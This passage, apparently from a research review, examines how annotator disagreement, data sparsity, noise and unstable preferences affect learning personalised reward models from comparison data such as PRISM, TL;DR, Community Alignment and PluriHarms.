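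How researchers collect data also affects how much people disagree. Chen and colleagues point out that existing datasets, including TL;DR, rely on strict rubrics. When annotators follow a rubric for what to value, their choices hide some of the differences that a personal reward should capture. This is unfortunate because TL;DR has by far the most comparisons per user.

Ratings provide some evidence about which users are hard to predict. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, examined models that predict how individual annotators will rate a text, for example for politeness or hate speech. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and related the error for each annotator to two characteristics:

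- Disagreement is the share of other annotators who gave the same text a different rating, averaged over texts.
- Sparsity is the share of texts that the annotator did not rate.

The analysis compared annotators within the same dataset and algorithm, and adjusted for the number of test ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement raised the mean squared error by 2.5 per cent of the squared rating range (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 3.3). The same increase in sparsity raised it by 0.1 per cent, with an interval that included zero (−0.1 to 0.3).

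At first sight, the second result contradicts the theory, in which a user's error contains a term of order $r/m$ and so falls as the user answers more questions. But the regression is badly suited to detecting such a term. Consider a dataset of 10,000 texts and a model with five factors:

| Texts rated | Share not rated | $r/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.95% | 1 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| 500 | 95% | 0.01 |
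| 5,000 | 50% | 0.001 |

Going from 5 to 50 ratings reduces $r/m$ by 0.9 but changes sparsity by less than half a percentage point. Going from 500 to 5,000 reduces $r/m$ by 0.009 but changes sparsity by 45 points. The regression assumes that the error changes in proportion to sparsity, so it mostly reflects differences between annotators who supplied plenty of data. The regression also gives more weight to annotators with more test ratings.

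The comparison is also between different people, and annotators who rate more texts may differ in other ways, as Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would remove some of an annotator's training ratings at random and measure how the error for that person changes. If the error stayed the same when $m$ fell from 50 to 5, the algorithm would not be learning anything useful from individual ratings.

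The result for disagreement fits the theory better, because annotators with rare tastes, like the formality users in the earlier example, depend on factors that few others help to estimate. But careless annotators also disagree with others and are hard to predict, and the regression cannot distinguish them from annotators with rare tastes.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators use guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would probably improve the accuracy figures, but they could do so by removing the information needed to learn what individuals want.

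### Coverage

Several of the guarantees for individual users require each user to make at least as many comparisons as there are features. The median user in the Community Alignment sample made only one-eighteenth of that number.

Pooling the users improves coverage but doesn't solve the problem. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users in half and fitted a population reward to each half. The two reward vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, yet their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The first half's reward correctly predicted 67.0 per cent of the second half's choices, compared with 67.2 per cent for the second half's own reward.

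The data therefore determine rewards quite well for pairs like those people compared, but leave much of the vector undetermined. This is harmless if a system only has to predict similar choices, but it matters more if a developer trains a language model to maximise the reward, because the model may then produce text that differs from the compared responses in the undetermined directions.

Transfer between datasets was poor. The population reward from PRISM predicted 59.8 per cent of choices on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6 per cent for the pretrained reward model and 70.5 per cent for a reward fitted to Community Alignment itself. This may be due to poor coverage, differences in taste between the two groups of participants, or a worse fit caused by the small amount of data per PRISM user.

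PRISM also violates the assumption, made by most of the bounds, that all users' pairs come from a common distribution. Its participants held live conversations with the language models, so the pairs they compared depended on what they chose to talk about. None of the experiments described here measures how much this violation affects the estimates.

### The noise in people's choices

Lee and colleagues checked how accurate the Bradley–Terry model's predicted probabilities are. Assigning 50 per cent to every choice gives an average log-loss of 0.693. A single reward did only slightly better on PRISM, with 0.686. It did worse on TL;DR, with 0.757 after 100 comparisons per training user and 0.728 after 150. It predicted the winner about 60 per cent of the time, but its probabilities were too extreme.

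VRF lowered the loss to 0.635 on PRISM and to 0.686 and 0.720 on TL;DR. On PRISM, it reduced the typical gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. These results show that the scale of a fitted reward can be badly wrong, which matters when a developer adds up rewards across users. They do not show whether real choices follow the logistic curve, because a model that fits noise will be overconfident even if choices do follow the curve. They also do not measure how consistency differs between users, so they do not test the theory's assumption of a common, known noise level.

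Repeated comparisons would help, because they limit how well any model could do. If a user picks the first response with probability $p$, two independent answers agree with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2p-1)^2$, and the best possible prediction is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|2p-1|$. Averaging over pairs and users, an agreement rate of $A$ implies that the best possible accuracy lies between

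$$A\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{2A-1}.$$

If people repeated their choices 80 per cent of the time, an ideal model would predict 80 to 89 per cent of choices correctly, and current models would fall far short of that. If people repeated only 60 per cent of their choices, an ideal model would be right 60 to 72 per cent of the time, and an accuracy of 67 per cent might already be close to the limit. Comparing how often people repeat their own choices with how often different people agree on the same pairs would show how much of the predictable part of their choices is personal.

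### Whether preferences are stable

Such repeats are rare in public comparison data, but some people have rated two very similar items on a scale from 0 to 100. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses these cases to argue that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences. It counts a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36 per cent) were.

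In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One person rated the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, depending on what comes to mind. However, they selected these cases because the ratings differed, so we cannot use the figures to estimate how often people rate identical material consistently. Inconsistent ratings of a greeting also matter less than inconsistent ratings of medical advice.

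The wording of a prompt also affected ratings. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent. On these, 71 per cent of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 per cent differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version.

Ratings may make people's comparisons seem less stable than they are. If someone is more generous one day than another, all their ratings shift, but the difference between two responses they see side by side does not. But someone who cares about accuracy one day and friendliness the next will also make inconsistent comparisons.

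How much this matters depends on the kind of inconsistency. Independent errors are part of the Bradley–Terry model, and more comparisons average them out. Moods and contexts, however, affect many answers at once. Suppose a user's weights in each session equal their long-term weights plus a random shift with variance $\tau^2$. With $m$ comparisons spread evenly over $S$ sessions, the squared error in a weight has a part that falls like $1/m$ and another of about $\tau^2/S$, which the sample-size bounds do not include. Spreading fifty comparisons evenly over ten sessions instead of one reduces this second part to a tenth.

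Inconsistency may also be related to what people prefer. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The rating scale could explain part of the relationship between consistency and harm ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the relationship is real, giving more weight to consistent users would also shift the collective result towards stricter judgements.

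Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer noise models could handle these problems. They reply that a single noise parameter would treat non-attitudes, which contain no information about values, the same as constructed preferences, which contain some. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

People's values may also change over longer periods. Freedman proposes keeping the reward basis fixed and periodically learning weights for a new group of participants. This would save a great deal of data if people came to weigh the same considerations differently, but it would fail if they began to care about something outside the span of the original factors. The demonstration used simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, all defined by weights on the same six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty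 and authority. The considerations therefore stayed the same by design, and it is an open question whether they do in real populations.
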